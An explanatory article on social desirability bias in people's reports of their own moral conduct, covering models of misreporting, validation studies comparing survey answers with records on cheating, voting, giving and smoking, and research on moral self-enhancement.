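# Can People's Reports of Their Own Moral Conduct Be Trusted? Social Desirability Bias and the Elicitation of Human Values

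## What is a moral self-report, and why might it be false?

A self-report is what a person says about their own conduct, traits or attitudes when asked. Researchers who study honesty, generosity or law-breaking rely heavily on self-reports, and most of their questions have an answer that sounds better than the others. Social desirability bias is the systematic shift in people's answers away from the truth and toward what they think others approve of. Psychologists and survey researchers have worried about it since the 1950s. It now also concerns people who build AI systems, because some of them ask the public about its values to set a system's aims, a practice known as value elicitation.

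In 2008 the Josephson Institute, an ethics organisation in Los Angeles, surveyed 29,760 students at 100 randomly selected American high schools. The students filled in the questionnaire in class, according to a summary of the institute's *The Ethics of American Youth* (2008). Of those surveyed, 64% said they had cheated on a test in the past year, according to Education Week's *Education Report Roundup* (2008).

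The 64% figure is the share of students who admitted to cheating, which may differ from the share who cheated. *The Ethics of American Youth* (2008), a Neatorama blog post about the survey, reports that 93% of the students were satisfied with their own ethics and character, and that 26% confessed to lying on at least one or two of the survey's questions. Nobody knows which questions they lied on. A student who lied may have cheated and denied it, or may have invented some cheating to look bold. The confession of lying is also a self-report, so it may be false too. The share who cheated could be a good deal higher than 64%, but the questionnaire can't show by how much.

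Researchers ask people about their own moral conduct anyway, for good reasons. Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, a guide for personality researchers, point out that nobody else has as much information about a person as that person does. They give academic cheating as an example of conduct that usually has no witness. Even a witness sees only the act, and cannot tell whether someone who steals a candy bar is hungry, bored or protesting against corporations. Self-reports are also very inexpensive to collect.

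### The true answer, the given answer and the norm

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review written mainly for economists, describes social desirability bias with three quantities. For a given respondent, y* is her true answer, y is the answer she gives, and N is the norm she perceives, meaning the answer she believes a typical member of her reference group thinks one ought to give. She expects someone to judge her answer against N, so she is reluctant to depart from it. She is also reluctant to misreport, because most people find lying at least a little unpleasant. If y* and N agree, she has no conflict, but if they differ, she may move her answer from y* towards N.

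For a yes-or-no question this comes down to one comparison: a student who cheated will deny it if admitting it feels worse than lying about it. For a question with a numerical answer, a simple formula gives the flavour (Bursztyn and colleagues leave the trade-off in words, so the formula is only an illustration). Suppose each cost grows with the square of the distance, and the respondent picks the y that makes a(y − N)² + b(y − y*)² as small as possible. Here a is how much she minds violating the norm, and b is how much she minds misreporting. The solution is

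y = y* + [a / (a + b)] × (N − y*).

Someone who volunteered for two hours last month, thinks her peers expect six, and dislikes misreporting as much as she dislikes appearing to fall short will say four. People whose conduct matches the norm report it accurately, and the further someone's conduct is from the norm, the more they distort their report.

Because N is a belief about other people, the bias can also make people report worse conduct than their own. A boy whose friends all copy their homework and laugh at those who don't may overstate how much he cheats. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, make the same observation about racist views, which people hide in some circles and flaunt in others.

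### Three motives

Why would violating N cost anything? Bursztyn and colleagues separate three motives.

A moral self-report might be false because the person fears a material loss. Someone who admits to benefit fraud may lose the benefit, and a student whose teacher collects the forms may fear that admitting to cheating will lower their grade. Material self-interest can also produce flattering answers when respondents have nothing to fear but hope for some future benefit from the people asking.

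People may also give false reports to protect their social image, which is how they think others see them. For example, a woman who stayed home on election day might tell an interviewer that she voted. The only penalty she faces for telling the truth is the interviewer's lower opinion of her.

The last is self-image, how people see themselves, which operates even without an audience. A man who thinks of himself as honest fills in a web form he is certain nobody can trace, and still ticks "never" beside a question about stealing, because any other answer would be an admission to himself. Bursztyn and colleagues connect this to research on motivated reasoning, in which people notice and remember the evidence that suits them.

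Blair and colleagues object that the term "social desirability" leaves open who desires the answer and why the respondent should care, and that it fits badly when the respondent fears prison. They prefer "sensitivity bias", with social desirability as one part of it. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since both groups count nearly the same pressures, and the older, more common term is adequate if it covers all three motives.

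Their theory is also useful because it gives conditions for when the bias appears. The respondent must have someone in mind, think that person can work out their answer, believe that person prefers a particular answer, and expect to be worse off for not giving it. Blair and colleagues hold that all four conditions are necessary. In the classroom example, the student has the teacher in mind. A sealed, unsigned envelope removes the second condition, and if the student trusts the envelope, the reason to lie disappears. But Blair and colleagues allow that the person in mind may be the respondent, who knows the answer even when the envelope is sealed.

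The choice of remedy therefore depends on why people misreport. Indirect questioning methods estimate how common a behaviour is in a group without revealing any one person's answer. Bursztyn and colleagues expect these methods to help when people worry about material consequences or their social image, but not when they are hiding the answer from themselves. For those people, they suggest asking what others do, using more forgiving wording, or offering payment for accuracy where answers can be checked against a fact, though they call the evidence on forgiving wording mixed. A null result from an anonymity experiment is therefore ambiguous. If admissions do not rise when researchers withhold names, respondents may have been truthful all along, or they may have been protecting their self-image, which they could do even when anonymous.

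### How the idea developed

In a 1957 book, Allen Edwards used "social desirability" mainly for a property of test items rather than a motive: judges can rate each statement on a personality test from undesirable to desirable. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, criticised the scale Edwards had built from such items because a desirable answer may also be true: a college student who denies having disturbed sleep may simply sleep well. They treated social desirability as a person's need for approval, and tried to detect it with statements that are admirable but improbable, such as never having intensely disliked anyone.

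Paulhus (1984), in *Two-Component Models of Socially Desirable Responding*, split the tendency to give socially desirable answers into self-deception and impression management, which is knowingly shaping one's answers to look good to others. When he compared anonymous with public conditions, scores rose most in public on the scales most closely tied to impression management, as one would expect if only that component needs an audience. Survey methodologists put more weight on the situation than on the person. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, reviewed work on topics such as drug use and abortion. They concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, and that respondents edit their answers more or less deliberately.

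### Four ways to be wrong about cheating

Imagine four students who all copied an answer from a neighbour last spring and who all tick "no".

- Ana remembers it perfectly well and does not want the teacher to know. She is lying.
- Ben remembers the test as one where he knew the material and only glanced across to confirm it. He thinks of himself as someone who doesn't cheat, and his "no" is sincere. This is moral self-enhancement: he rates himself as morally better than the evidence supports.
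- Carla has forgotten. It was a ten-minute quiz eleven months ago.
- Dev remembers, and would tell anyone who asked, but to him "cheating on a test" means bringing in notes or stealing the paper.

Only Ana and Ben show social desirability bias. Blair and colleagues distinguish people who will not admit something even to themselves from people who just don't put in the effort to recall it. Carla's answer is false, but she wasn't trying to look good. A shorter recall period would help her, whereas a promise of secrecy would not. Dev needs a question that names the act ("looked at another student's answers") without the moral label. *Student Perspectives On Behaviors That Constitute Cheating* (Higbee, Schultz and Sanford, 2011) followed up an earlier study that had found considerable disagreement over what counts as cheating, both between students and faculty and within each group. Frequency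 words can also mean different things to different people. Education Week (2007) reported a complaint that nobody could tell how often teenagers in another survey broke the rules without knowing what they meant by "sometimes".

The four are less distinct than the students' examples suggest. Dev may have adopted his narrow definition because it lets him off, and Carla may have forgotten the quiz partly because it was unpleasant to remember. Ana could also become like Ben. Paulhus and Vazire note that a person who repeats a flattering self-presentation often enough can come to believe it, so that a statement that began as a lie becomes an honest self-report.

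Paulhus recommended that personality researchers control for impression management but not for self-deception. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe someone's personality, since a rosy view of oneself is part of it. But if the aim is to find out how many students copied, Ben's answer distorts the count as much as Ana's.

### Counting the errors

To measure such errors a researcher needs a validation study, which checks each person's answer against a record of what that person did. It yields two numbers. The false negative rate is the share of people who say they did not do the thing, among those who did it. The false positive rate is the share who say they did it, among those who did not. The two rates have different groups underneath them, and both feed into the total:

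reported share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Suppose 80 of 100 students cheated, 16 of those 80 denied it, and the 20 who didn't cheat told the truth. The false negative rate is then 20%, the false positive rate is zero, and 64% of the students report cheating. The survey result would be the same if 64 students had cheated and everyone had answered truthfully.

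Trends in self-reports have the same weakness. HuffPost's *Cheating, Lying And Stealing Among High School Students Is On The Decline* reported that the share of students admitting to exam cheating in the Josephson Institute's surveys fell from 59% in 2010 to 51% in 2012. Students may have cheated less, but the same drop would appear if 65% cheated in both years, nobody confessed falsely, and the false negative rate rose from about 9% to about 22%.

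Bursztyn and colleagues use the rates of false negatives and false positives to distinguish social desirability bias from noise. Careless answering produces errors in both directions, whereas the bias produces many false negatives and few false positives for shameful conduct, and the reverse for admirable conduct. Both patterns appear in the studies they collect, and the rates can be very high. In a Ugandan study by Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 85% of tax-evading firms denied evading tax. The inference is a little weaker for shameful conduct, because people also forget things they did more easily than they recall things they never did. Admirable conduct is a better test because forgetting a donation makes a person look worse, so simple forgetting is a poor explanation when people claim more good deeds than the records show.

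### Conduct, standards and predictions

All of this assumes that y* exists, which depends on what the question is about. Moral surveys include at least three kinds of question. "Did you cheat on a test in the past year?" is about past conduct. "Is it wrong to cheat on a test?" is about a person's standards. "Would you cheat if you were sure of not being caught?" is about what they say they would do. Questionnaires often mix them. Crowne and Marlowe's scale has one item on whether the respondent has ever taken advantage of someone and another on whether they would probably slip into a movie without paying if sure nobody saw.

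A question about past conduct has a true answer, at least once it defines the act, and sometimes a record of that conduct exists. But such a record cannot show that someone was insincere about her moral standards. A student who calls cheating wrong and then cheats has failed to live up to her standard, not misreported it. She may also never have considered the matter until she was asked. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs each person to hold a single true value before the question comes, and that people who hold no specific attitude will often answer anyway. Those people have no true value for their answers to depart from, so the formal definition of the bias does not apply.

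Mixing up the three makes surveys appear to contradict each other. In the 2007 Education Week article, 75% of the teenagers in one survey said they would "never" cheat, while six in ten in the Josephson Institute's 2006 study admitted cheating on a test in the past year. Michael Josephson, the institute's founder, expressed surprise at how few teenagers in the other survey reported breaking rules. Some of the difference may come from who answered, and some from false answers. But saying you would never cheat is also a different claim from saying you haven't cheated in the past year, and a teenager can sincerely make the first claim while knowing the second is false.

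Economists make a related distinction between a stated preference, which is what a person says they value or would choose, and a revealed preference, which is what their actual choices suggest they value. Choices still need interpreting, because a person who keeps money that reached them by mistake may be greedy, short of rent, or unaware of it. Using data from a 2018 study by Alem and colleagues, Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that 65% of participants said they would return money sent to them in error, and 32% sent any back. They include this result in their evidence on moral behaviour, alongside studies in which people cheated and then denied it. But a person who denies cheating contradicts something they have already done, while a participant who says she would return the money may believe it. She could be wrong because she predicted her own behaviour badly, without any wish to look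 good.

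## How far do people's reports differ from recorded conduct?

Researchers can compare what people report with what they did only where the conduct left a trace, such as a bank transfer, a crossed-off name on an electoral roll, or a chemical in the blood. Even then, many researchers compare a survey total with an official total instead of checking individuals, or ask the same thing in two ways and compare the results. Both methods are cheap but can give the wrong answer.

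### Why totals are not enough

In January 2005, about two weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, pollsters asked the British public about donations to the relief appeal. Only 15% said they hadn't given, according to UK Fundraising, a news site for charity fundraisers. The organisers had by then received about 3 million donations, in a country of 24.1 million households. Presumably many people exaggerated, but the totals can't show which ones, and part of the gap may have other causes. Couples may both have claimed the same gift, some people may have given through other channels, and donors may have been more willing to talk to a pollster.

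Who takes part in a survey can matter more than what they say. Kleven (2022), in *The effect of nonresponse and measurement errors on turnout estimates*, compared official turnout in Norwegian general elections with the turnout people reported to Statistics Norway's election survey. The survey overstated turnout by 6 to 15 percentage points in every election from 1969 to 2021. These totals alone can't show how much of the gap came from false claims, but Norway keeps records of who voted, so Kleven could look up everyone in the sample, including those who never answered. In the 2017 sample, 79.7% had voted. Among those who took part in the survey, about 87% had voted, and 89.5% said they had. False claims therefore account for only about two of the nearly ten points by which the survey overstated turnout. The rest arose because non-voters are less willing to answer election surveys.

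Comparing two ways of asking is no more reliable. *Pro-environmental behavior is exaggerated on self-report questionnaires* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes an experiment by Katharina Koller and colleagues with 388 Americans. Some answered ordinary questions about what they do to prevent litter. Others saw the same items mixed with decoys ("I have a dog") and only had to say how many statements applied to them. People claimed more good behaviour on the ordinary questions. Without a record of anyone's littering, we can't tell whether they were exaggerating or whether people given the longer list miscounted.

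Researchers usually assume that the question that gets the most people to admit something shameful is the most accurate. Höglinger and Jann call this the "more-is-better" assumption in *More is not always better* (2018). It holds only if every extra admission is true. Bursztyn and colleagues make the same point, noting that false and true positives can't be told apart without checking each answer against that person's record.

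Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If p is the true share of people who engaged in the conduct, the reported share is p(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p)(false positive rate). Many combinations of these three numbers give the same reported share, and that share can be correct even when a large fraction of the guilty deny what they did.

### Two games for two dollars

Höglinger and Jann designed an experiment to measure both errors. In November 2013 they advertised a survey on "Mood and Personality" on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The survey paid $1, and respondents could win another $2 in one of two games with an on-screen die, assigned at random. The analysis covers 6,152 people.

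In the prediction game, a player privately predicts the result of a die roll, rolls the die, and wins a prize if she says she was right. Nobody can catch her if she lies. But a correct prediction happens one time in six, so if more than a sixth of players claim the prize, the excess must be due to cheating. Among players who later answered a direct question about cheating, about 41% had claimed the prize, 24 percentage points more than the roughly 17% expected by chance.

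In the roll-a-six game, players win by rolling a six. The software recorded every roll, so Höglinger and Jann knew exactly who had cheated. They didn't tell players about the recording, but it was obvious that a website could record the rolls of its own die. Only about 5% of players cheated.

The survey ended with four sensitive questions, on shoplifting, tax returns, voting, and finally whether the respondent had honestly reported the result of the game. Höglinger and Jann had promised that the answers would not affect anyone's payment. For those who faced the direct question, the formula gives:

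- Prediction game: 0.24 × (1 − 0.90) + 0.76 × 0 = 0.024, or about 2%.
- Roll-a-six game: 0.04 × (1 − 0.29) + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.038, or about 4%.

In the prediction game, nine in ten cheaters denied cheating, and the reported cheating rate was about a tenth of the actual rate. In the roll-a-six game, the reported and actual rates were both 4%, even though 29% of cheaters denied cheating. About 1% of the honest players, a much larger group, said they had cheated, which offset these denials.

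The 29% is based on only about 15 cheats (4% of 382 people). Four or five of them denied cheating, and a similar number of mistaken confessions cancelled out those denials. Another run of the game could easily produce 10% or 50%. The 90% for the prediction game is based on about 90 cheats, but Höglinger and Jann could not see who had cheated, so they made two assumptions. They assumed that everyone who predicted correctly claimed the prize, which is plausible because 515 of the 516 people who rolled a six in the other game did so. They also assumed that honest winners falsely confess as rarely as honest losers, so any admissions above that rate among people who claimed to have won must come from cheats. Their conclusions held when they assumed instead that honest winners never falsely confess.

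So many more people denied cheating in the prediction game most likely because they could do so without being caught. A player whose roll was on file gained little from lying about it, but the researchers could not learn that a player had lied about a private prediction unless she admitted it. The cheats in the two games were also different sorts of people, because someone who cheats when the software records the roll may not care much who knows, or may not have understood the rules. Höglinger and Jann point out that some false answers were probably sincere. A player could roll several times and overlook the rule that only the first roll counted, or could persuade herself that she had predicted the number.

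The remaining players answered one of three indirect questions, which work by mixing chance into each answer:

- In the crosswise version, the respondent considers two questions together, such as whether she cheated and whether her mother's birthday falls in January or February, and says only whether her two answers are the same or different.
- In the unrelated-question version, she thinks of an acquaintance's house number. If it begins with a digit from 1 to 5, which happens about 78% of the time, she answers the question about cheating. Otherwise she answers one about her mother's birthday.
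- In the forced-response version, she picks one of twelve boxes in her head and then uncovers the instructions inside them. Hers may tell her to answer truthfully, to tick "yes", or to tick "no".

Höglinger and Jann knew the odds in each case, so they could estimate from a group's answers how many had cheated. The table gives the results for all four kinds of question, using rounded figures that Bursztyn and colleagues extracted from the study.

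| Game and question | Cheated | Estimate from answers | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, direct | 24% | 2% | 90% | 0% |
| Prediction, crosswise | 27% | 15% | 72% | 11% |
| Prediction, unrelated question | 26% | 4% | 85% | 0% |
| Prediction, forced response | 27% | 1% | 91% | −2% |
| Roll-a-six, direct | 4% | 4% | 29% | 1% |
| Roll-a-six, crosswise | 6% | 14% | 47% | 12% |
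| Roll-a-six, unrelated question | 5% | 5% | 45% | 3% |
| Roll-a-six, forced response | 5% | −2% | 59% | −4% |

A share cannot be negative, but the forced-response rows contain negative estimates because some people whose box contained the instruction to tick "yes" ticked "no".

The crosswise rows show how much the individual check matters. By the more-is-better assumption, the crosswise question was the best of the four, since it gave the highest estimate for four of the five behaviours that Höglinger and Jann asked about. Comparing totals for the prediction game would also have favoured it, because its estimate of 15% was the closest to the true 27%. But only about half of that 15% came from cheats who admitted it (0.27 × 0.28, or 7.6 points). The rest came from honest players wrongly counted as cheats (0.73 × 0.107, or 7.8 points). In the roll-a-six game, the same error turned a cheating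 rate of 6% into an estimate of 14%.

Höglinger and Jann suspect that confusion caused the false positives, and it would not take much. People who answer a crosswise question at random will say "same" half the time, so the estimation formula estimates that half of them cheated. If a quarter of the honest players had answered at random and everyone else had followed the instructions, the false positive rate would have been about 12%, close to what they found.

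The direct question classified the largest share of people correctly in both games, though its lead over two of the indirect versions was very small in the prediction game. The participants were American online workers playing for two dollars, and half of them had already done 50 or more such studies, so a 90% denial rate shouldn't be assumed for theft or adultery. There is still reason to check individuals, because the same errors could arise in any survey that uses these questions.

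### Six domains

*The Social Desirability Atlas*, a 2025 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, collects studies that meet this standard, requiring an individual-level record for each. Ten of the studies compare a direct question with at least one other technique, and nine more use only the direct question. The collection isn't meant to be complete, and researchers probably obtain records mostly where they already suspect false answers, so an average over these studies would be a poor guide to surveys in general.

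The table shows a selection from their six domains: crime, economic outcomes, education, health, moral behaviour and voting. Where the true figure is 100%, everyone in the sample had done what they were asked about.

| Domain | Conduct | Recorded | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Has a prior conviction | 100% | 58% |
| Crime | Drove drunk in the past year | 100% | 54% |
| Crime | Average number of arrests | 1.78 | 1.02 |
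| Economic | Went bankrupt in the past year | 100% | 71% |
| Economic | Received unemployment benefits | 100% | 87% |
| Education | Ever failed a class | 30% | 29% |
| Education | Completed tertiary education | 37% | 43% |
| Health | Smoked during pregnancy | 15% | 13% |
| Health | Had a Covid vaccination | 67% | 69% |
| Health | Minutes of physical activity | 23 | 49 |
| Moral behaviour | Cheated in the prediction game | 24% | 2% |
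| Moral behaviour | Median gift to one charity | €15 | €25 |
| Voting | Did not vote (Norway) | 14% | 11% |
| Voting | Did not vote (UK, 2017) | 13% | 10% |

In nearly every row of the table, people misreport their conduct in the flattering direction, but the size of the error ranges from one percentage point to more than forty. Reports about crime are the least accurate overall. Some studies outside this table found even more misreporting, with most tax-evading firms and most people guilty of benefit fraud denying it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that questions about crime trigger all three motives for misreporting at once.

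For eleven items they could calculate both error rates, and in all eleven the larger error is the one social desirability bias would produce. One of the eleven tests a prediction rather than a report of past conduct, because it concerns money that participants said they would return. They describe the gap between the two rates for undesirable conduct as "several orders of magnitude", which is too strong for their own figures, though in most of the studies one rate is still between 15 and 30 times the other. Among pregnant women, for example, 18% of smokers denied smoking, while 1% of non-smokers said they smoked.

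Several of the samples are small. The figures for drunk driving and bankruptcy come from a 1976 study with about 60 people for each, and those for failing a class come from 63 students. The row on physical activity compares people's own estimates with motion sensor readings, which may not cover the same activities. The table is better read as a rough ordering of topics than as a set of precise rates.

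### Gifts to charity

Giving is the clearest case of recorded good conduct, since charities record who gave what. Bekkers and Wiepking (2011), in *Accuracy of Self-reports on Donations to Charitable Organizations*, matched the answers of 191 people in a Dutch survey to one health charity's database. Reported gifts were significantly higher than recorded ones. Bursztyn and colleagues cite figures from the study for 105 donors, whose median reported gift was €25 and median recorded gift was €15.

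Reported and recorded amounts were also very strongly correlated, so the people who claimed to give more generally did give more. Researchers could therefore use the survey to pick out the most generous donors fairly well, but it would badly overstate the charity's income from Dutch households. Comparisons between groups are harder, because Bekkers and Wiepking found that more educated people exaggerated more and people with higher household incomes exaggerated less. A survey would therefore overstate the effect of education on giving and understate the effect of income.

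*Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) compared the personality traits of 1,916 people with their behaviour on two paid tests of dishonesty. It confirmed a link between that behaviour and Honesty-Humility, a trait measured by self-report questionnaires, so people's descriptions of themselves carry some information about who will cheat. The study doesn't test whether people truthfully report particular acts, though. The link could also hold even if everyone flattered themselves by the same amount, because it depends on how people rank relative to one another.

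Lee and Sargeant (2011), in *Dealing With Social Desirability Bias*, wrote to 1,500 active donors to a British animal charity and received 410 usable replies. They asked how much each person had given by mail or direct debit in the past 12 months, and compared the answers with the charity's database. Of these donors, 11.8% got the figure right, 22.4% reported too little and 65.3% reported too much. The largest understatement was £50, and the largest overstatement was £385.

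Lee and Sargeant argue that faulty memory would produce about as many understatements as overstatements, whereas nearly three times as many donors overstated their giving as understated it. This argument is reasonable for the number of errors but weaker for their size, because a donor who gave £20 can't understate it by more than £20 but can overstate it by any amount. Memory can also cause overstatement without any vanity. For instance, a donor may include a gift from 14 months ago because it feels recent. Lee and Sargeant suggest that people who can't recall an amount may fill the gap with what they think is normal, or with the belief that they are more generous than most. If so, poor memory and self-flattery both contribute to the error, as they did for Carla, the student who forgot her ten-minute quiz.

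In their data, donors prone to self-deception overstated their gifts more, but impression management scores were not significantly related to overstatement. The second result fits a postal survey, where there is no interviewer to impress. Their best model explained only 14% of the variation in overstatement. Everyone in the sample was an active donor, so the study does not measure how many people claim to give but never do.

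### Voting and smoking

The best evidence that people's reports of their own conduct can be trusted comes from Norway. Kleven compared survey answers about voting with the lists on which local officials cross off everyone who votes, using about 1,600 to 2,700 respondents in each of 13 elections. On average, 96% of answers agreed with the official record, with a low of 92% in 2001 and a high of 99% in 1969. In 2017, agreement was 95% in Britain and 98% in New Zealand, according to figures in Bursztyn and colleagues.

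But much of the agreement comes from voters, who had no reason to misreport. About 86% of the Norwegian respondents had voted, so if the interviewers had skipped the question and written "voted" on every form, they would have agreed with the records 86% of the time. The false positive rate, the share of nonvoters who said they had voted, is more informative. It was 26% across the Norwegian surveys, 27% in Britain and 29% in New Zealand. Only 1% of Norwegian voters denied having voted. For Norway, the formula gives 0.86 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.26 = 0.89, so 89% reported voting when 86% had.

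The share of non-voters who falsely claim to have voted has varied considerably over time. Kleven's figures imply that it was about 10% in 1969, about 36% in both 1985 and 2001, and about 24% in 2021. He suggests that the 2001 survey was unusual because interviewers had contacted the same people before the election and tried unusually hard to reach them afterwards, which may have brought in more reluctant and less careful respondents. Young people with little education also stand out. In 2009, 14.5% of the men in that group falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 4.8% of all respondents, although the group had only 76 people.

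Errors of this size can distort comparisons between groups even when the overall figure is nearly right. In Denmark, where researchers also have official turnout records, *Bias in Self-Reported Voting and How It Distorts Turnout Models* reports that false claims and nonresponse together hid a 25-percentage-point turnout gap between ethnic Danes and Danes of immigrant heritage, as well as a small gap between women and men. The relative size of the two errors varies from place to place. In a survey of about 3,000 Boston-area households, *Effects of Nonresponse, Measurement, and Coverage Bias in Survey Estimates of Voting* attributes the overestimate equally to both, whereas in Norway nonresponse was the larger source of error.

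Smoking follows a similar pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues include a study by Kvalvik and colleagues that compared 2,997 pregnant Norwegian women's answers with their blood levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The answers and blood tests agreed in 96% of cases, but 18% of the smokers said they didn't smoke. In a study of 114 female soldiers by Chan and colleagues, the agreement was 89% and a third of the smokers denied smoking.

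### Where the errors are large

Ordinary agreement rates exaggerate the differences between domains. Among people with something to hide, about 18% of pregnant smokers, 26% to 29% of non-voters and 33% of soldiers who smoked gave a false answer, and these are domains with a reputation for accuracy. The rate was 42% for convicted people, and it reached 75% or more only for benefit fraud, tax evasion and the prediction game.

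The seriousness of the conduct explains part of this ordering, since people have more to lose by admitting fraud than by admitting that they didn't vote. But it can't explain all of it, because the prediction game had the highest denial rate and involved two dollars and no possible punishment. Whether someone could check the answer also seems to matter, since players whose rolls were on file mostly told the truth. Yet 42% of convicted people denied convictions that were on record in the courts, so the possibility of a check doesn't guarantee honesty. Honesty may depend on whether respondents think the person asking has seen the record.

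The form of the answer also matters. A respondent who didn't vote would plainly be lying if she answered yes to "Did you vote?", but one asked "How much did you give?" can round up a little without feeling that she has lied. Two of the larger gaps in the table, for exercise and donations, are in amounts. People also misremember amounts more easily, so some of the difference is not due to wanting to look good.

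No study has tested any of these explanations in isolation. The studies differ in country, decade, interview method and sample size as well as in topic. Höglinger and Jann are unusual in varying the chance of detection while keeping the question nearly the same, but they also changed the kind of cheating.

### What the records leave out

Reports of rare conduct are hard to validate even with perfect records. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have done something, that 30% of them deny it, and that 1% of the innocent tick the wrong box. The survey then contains 70 true confessions and 99 false ones, so a researcher who took the confessions at face value would be studying mostly innocent people. Rare conduct also leaves few cases from which to estimate the denial rate. The roll-a-six game had only about 15 cheats to observe, so its estimate of that rate is very uncertain.

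For serious wrongs, the records mostly cover people who were caught. The 58% of convicted people who admit to a conviction have already faced a court, and some of their neighbours may know. A thief whom nobody suspects has much more to lose by answering honestly, and probably does so less often. He also has no official record of the theft, so if he confessed in a survey, a validation study would count his truthful answer as a false positive.

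Some of the people with the most to hide never answer, so checking answers against records leaves them out. More than two-thirds of the donors Lee and Sargeant wrote to did not reply. Kleven could measure the effect of nonresponse only because Norwegian law gives Statistics Norway access to the records of everyone entitled to vote.

Nobody keeps records of private conduct, such as who broke a confidence, was cruel to a child at home, or let a colleague take the blame. Bursztyn and colleagues name sexual behaviour, racist and xenophobic attitudes, and corruption as areas where they know of evidence of bias but have no individual-level records. In those areas researchers can only compare one way of asking with another, as Koller and colleagues had to do with their question about litter.

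## Do people believe they are better than they are?

A donor reports in a survey that she gave £50 to a charity, but the charity's database records £20. The database shows that her answer is wrong, but not whether she lied to look generous or believes that she gave £50.

Much of the evidence that people sincerely flatter themselves comes from the better-than-average effect. When psychologists ask people to rate their own honesty or fairness and then the average person's, most people rate themselves higher. This does not prove widespread self-delusion, because most people can be better than average, even though not everyone can, and those who are wrong about themselves may still have reasoned well.

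### How most people can be above average

Suppose nine people in an office each told one lie last month and the tenth told 41. The mean is five lies, so nine of the ten would be right to say they were more honest than average.

People also disagree about what counts as moral. A woman who never breaks a promise and a man who never refuses a friend may each think the other a little lax. If each judges everyone by the virtue they care about most, both can be above average by their own standard.

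Even people who use the same standard can reasonably overrate themselves relative to others, because they know more about themselves. For example, everyone in a class might expect to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz. A student who scores 9 might think that the quiz was probably easy and that she is probably good at the subject, and so guess that the others scored 7. If everyone scored 9, they would all make this guess and believe they beat the average. On a very hard quiz, they would all believe they fell below it. Moore and Small (2007) found that people do think they are above average on easy tasks and below average on difficult ones, and that the effect weakens when they learn how others did. Everyday honesty is a bit like the easy quiz, because most people know that they stole nothing this week but know much less about their neighbours.

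Each student in the quiz example knows her own score exactly and is wrong only about how it compares with the other students' scores. Moore and Healy (2008) complain that researchers often treat overestimating yourself and wrongly placing yourself above others as the same error. The better-than-average effect is about how people rank themselves against others, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone is mistaken about their own conduct.

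### The self-rating a person could justify

Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to separate the reasonable part of the better-than-average effect from the rest. They analysed answers from 270 online workers, who rated 30 traits on three seven-point scales: how well the trait described them, how well it described the average person, and how desirable it was. Ten traits concerned morality ("honest", "deceptive"), ten concerned competence and drive ("hard working", "lazy"), and ten concerned sociability ("warm", "rude"). On average, participants rated themselves 5.9 for "honest" and the average person 4.4, but they rated themselves lower than the average person for "sociable" (4.3 against 5.0).

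For each participant, Tappin and McKay fitted a line that predicts her rating of a trait from the trait's desirability. The steeper the line, the more she credits the person she is rating with good traits and the less with bad ones. For moral traits, the line rose by an average of 0.76 points per point of desirability when people rated themselves, and by 0.21 points when they rated the average person.

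Part of that gap is reasonable, for the same reason as in the quiz. Tappin and McKay imagine a typical person called Jane, who knows herself well but knows very little about the average person. She can sensibly rate the average person by starting from her own rating and moving towards the middle of the scale. The more alike people's self-ratings are, the less she should move.

To measure the resemblance, Tappin and McKay used each person's self-ratings to predict the group's average self-ratings. The slope of that prediction, which they call the coefficient of similarity, averaged 0.85 for moral traits. If Jane reasons well, then:

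slope for the average person = 0.85 × slope for herself

Tappin and McKay then worked backwards from the ratings that people gave the average person. A slope of 0.21 for the average person would justify a slope of 0.21 / 0.85, or about 0.25, for oneself. The actual slope was 0.76, which leaves an excess of about 0.5 that uncertainty about other people can't explain. Tappin and McKay call this excess irrational. (Their printed formula also adds a constant where the algebra calls for subtracting one, but this shifts all the justified ratings by the same amount and leaves the slopes alone.)

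| Traits | Similarity | Slope for self | Slope for average person | Justified slope for self | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Competence and drive | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Sociability | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

These are rounded averages, so they don't always subtract exactly. On average, there is no excess for sociability. People describe their own sociability in very different ways, so Jane has good reason to be unsure about everyone else's. Nearly everyone describes their own morality in the same very positive terms, but people don't allow for this when they rate others. Nine in ten participants had a positive excess on the moral traits, compared with half on sociability.

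"Irrational" here means inconsistent. Jane rates herself very highly and the average person much lower, even though the people around her rate themselves almost exactly as she rates herself. This doesn't show that she overrates her own honesty, because nobody measured how honest she is.

### Overrating oneself or underrating others

Jane could become consistent by lowering her opinion of herself, from a slope of 0.76 to 0.25, or by raising her opinion of the average person, from 0.21 to about 0.65 (0.85 × 0.76). The ratings fit both corrections equally well. Tappin and McKay acknowledge that the calculation describes putting others down if run forwards, and they ran it backwards because they wanted to measure self-inflation. They also concede that self-ratings may not reflect a person's actual moral character.

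The similarity figure is the weakest part of the method because it measures how alike people's self-descriptions are, which may differ from how alike their conduct is. If everyone claimed to be honest whatever they did, similarity would be close to 1, and the formula would class even an exceptionally honest person as irrational for noticing that she was exceptional. Tappin and McKay answer that so many kinds of behaviour can count as moral that most people's claims are about equally legitimate, and that people shouldn't allow themselves a flexible definition while denying it to everyone else. This answer works fairly well for a vague trait like "principled", but less well for "deceptive". They also accept that a low opinion of strangers may be prudent, since trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person.

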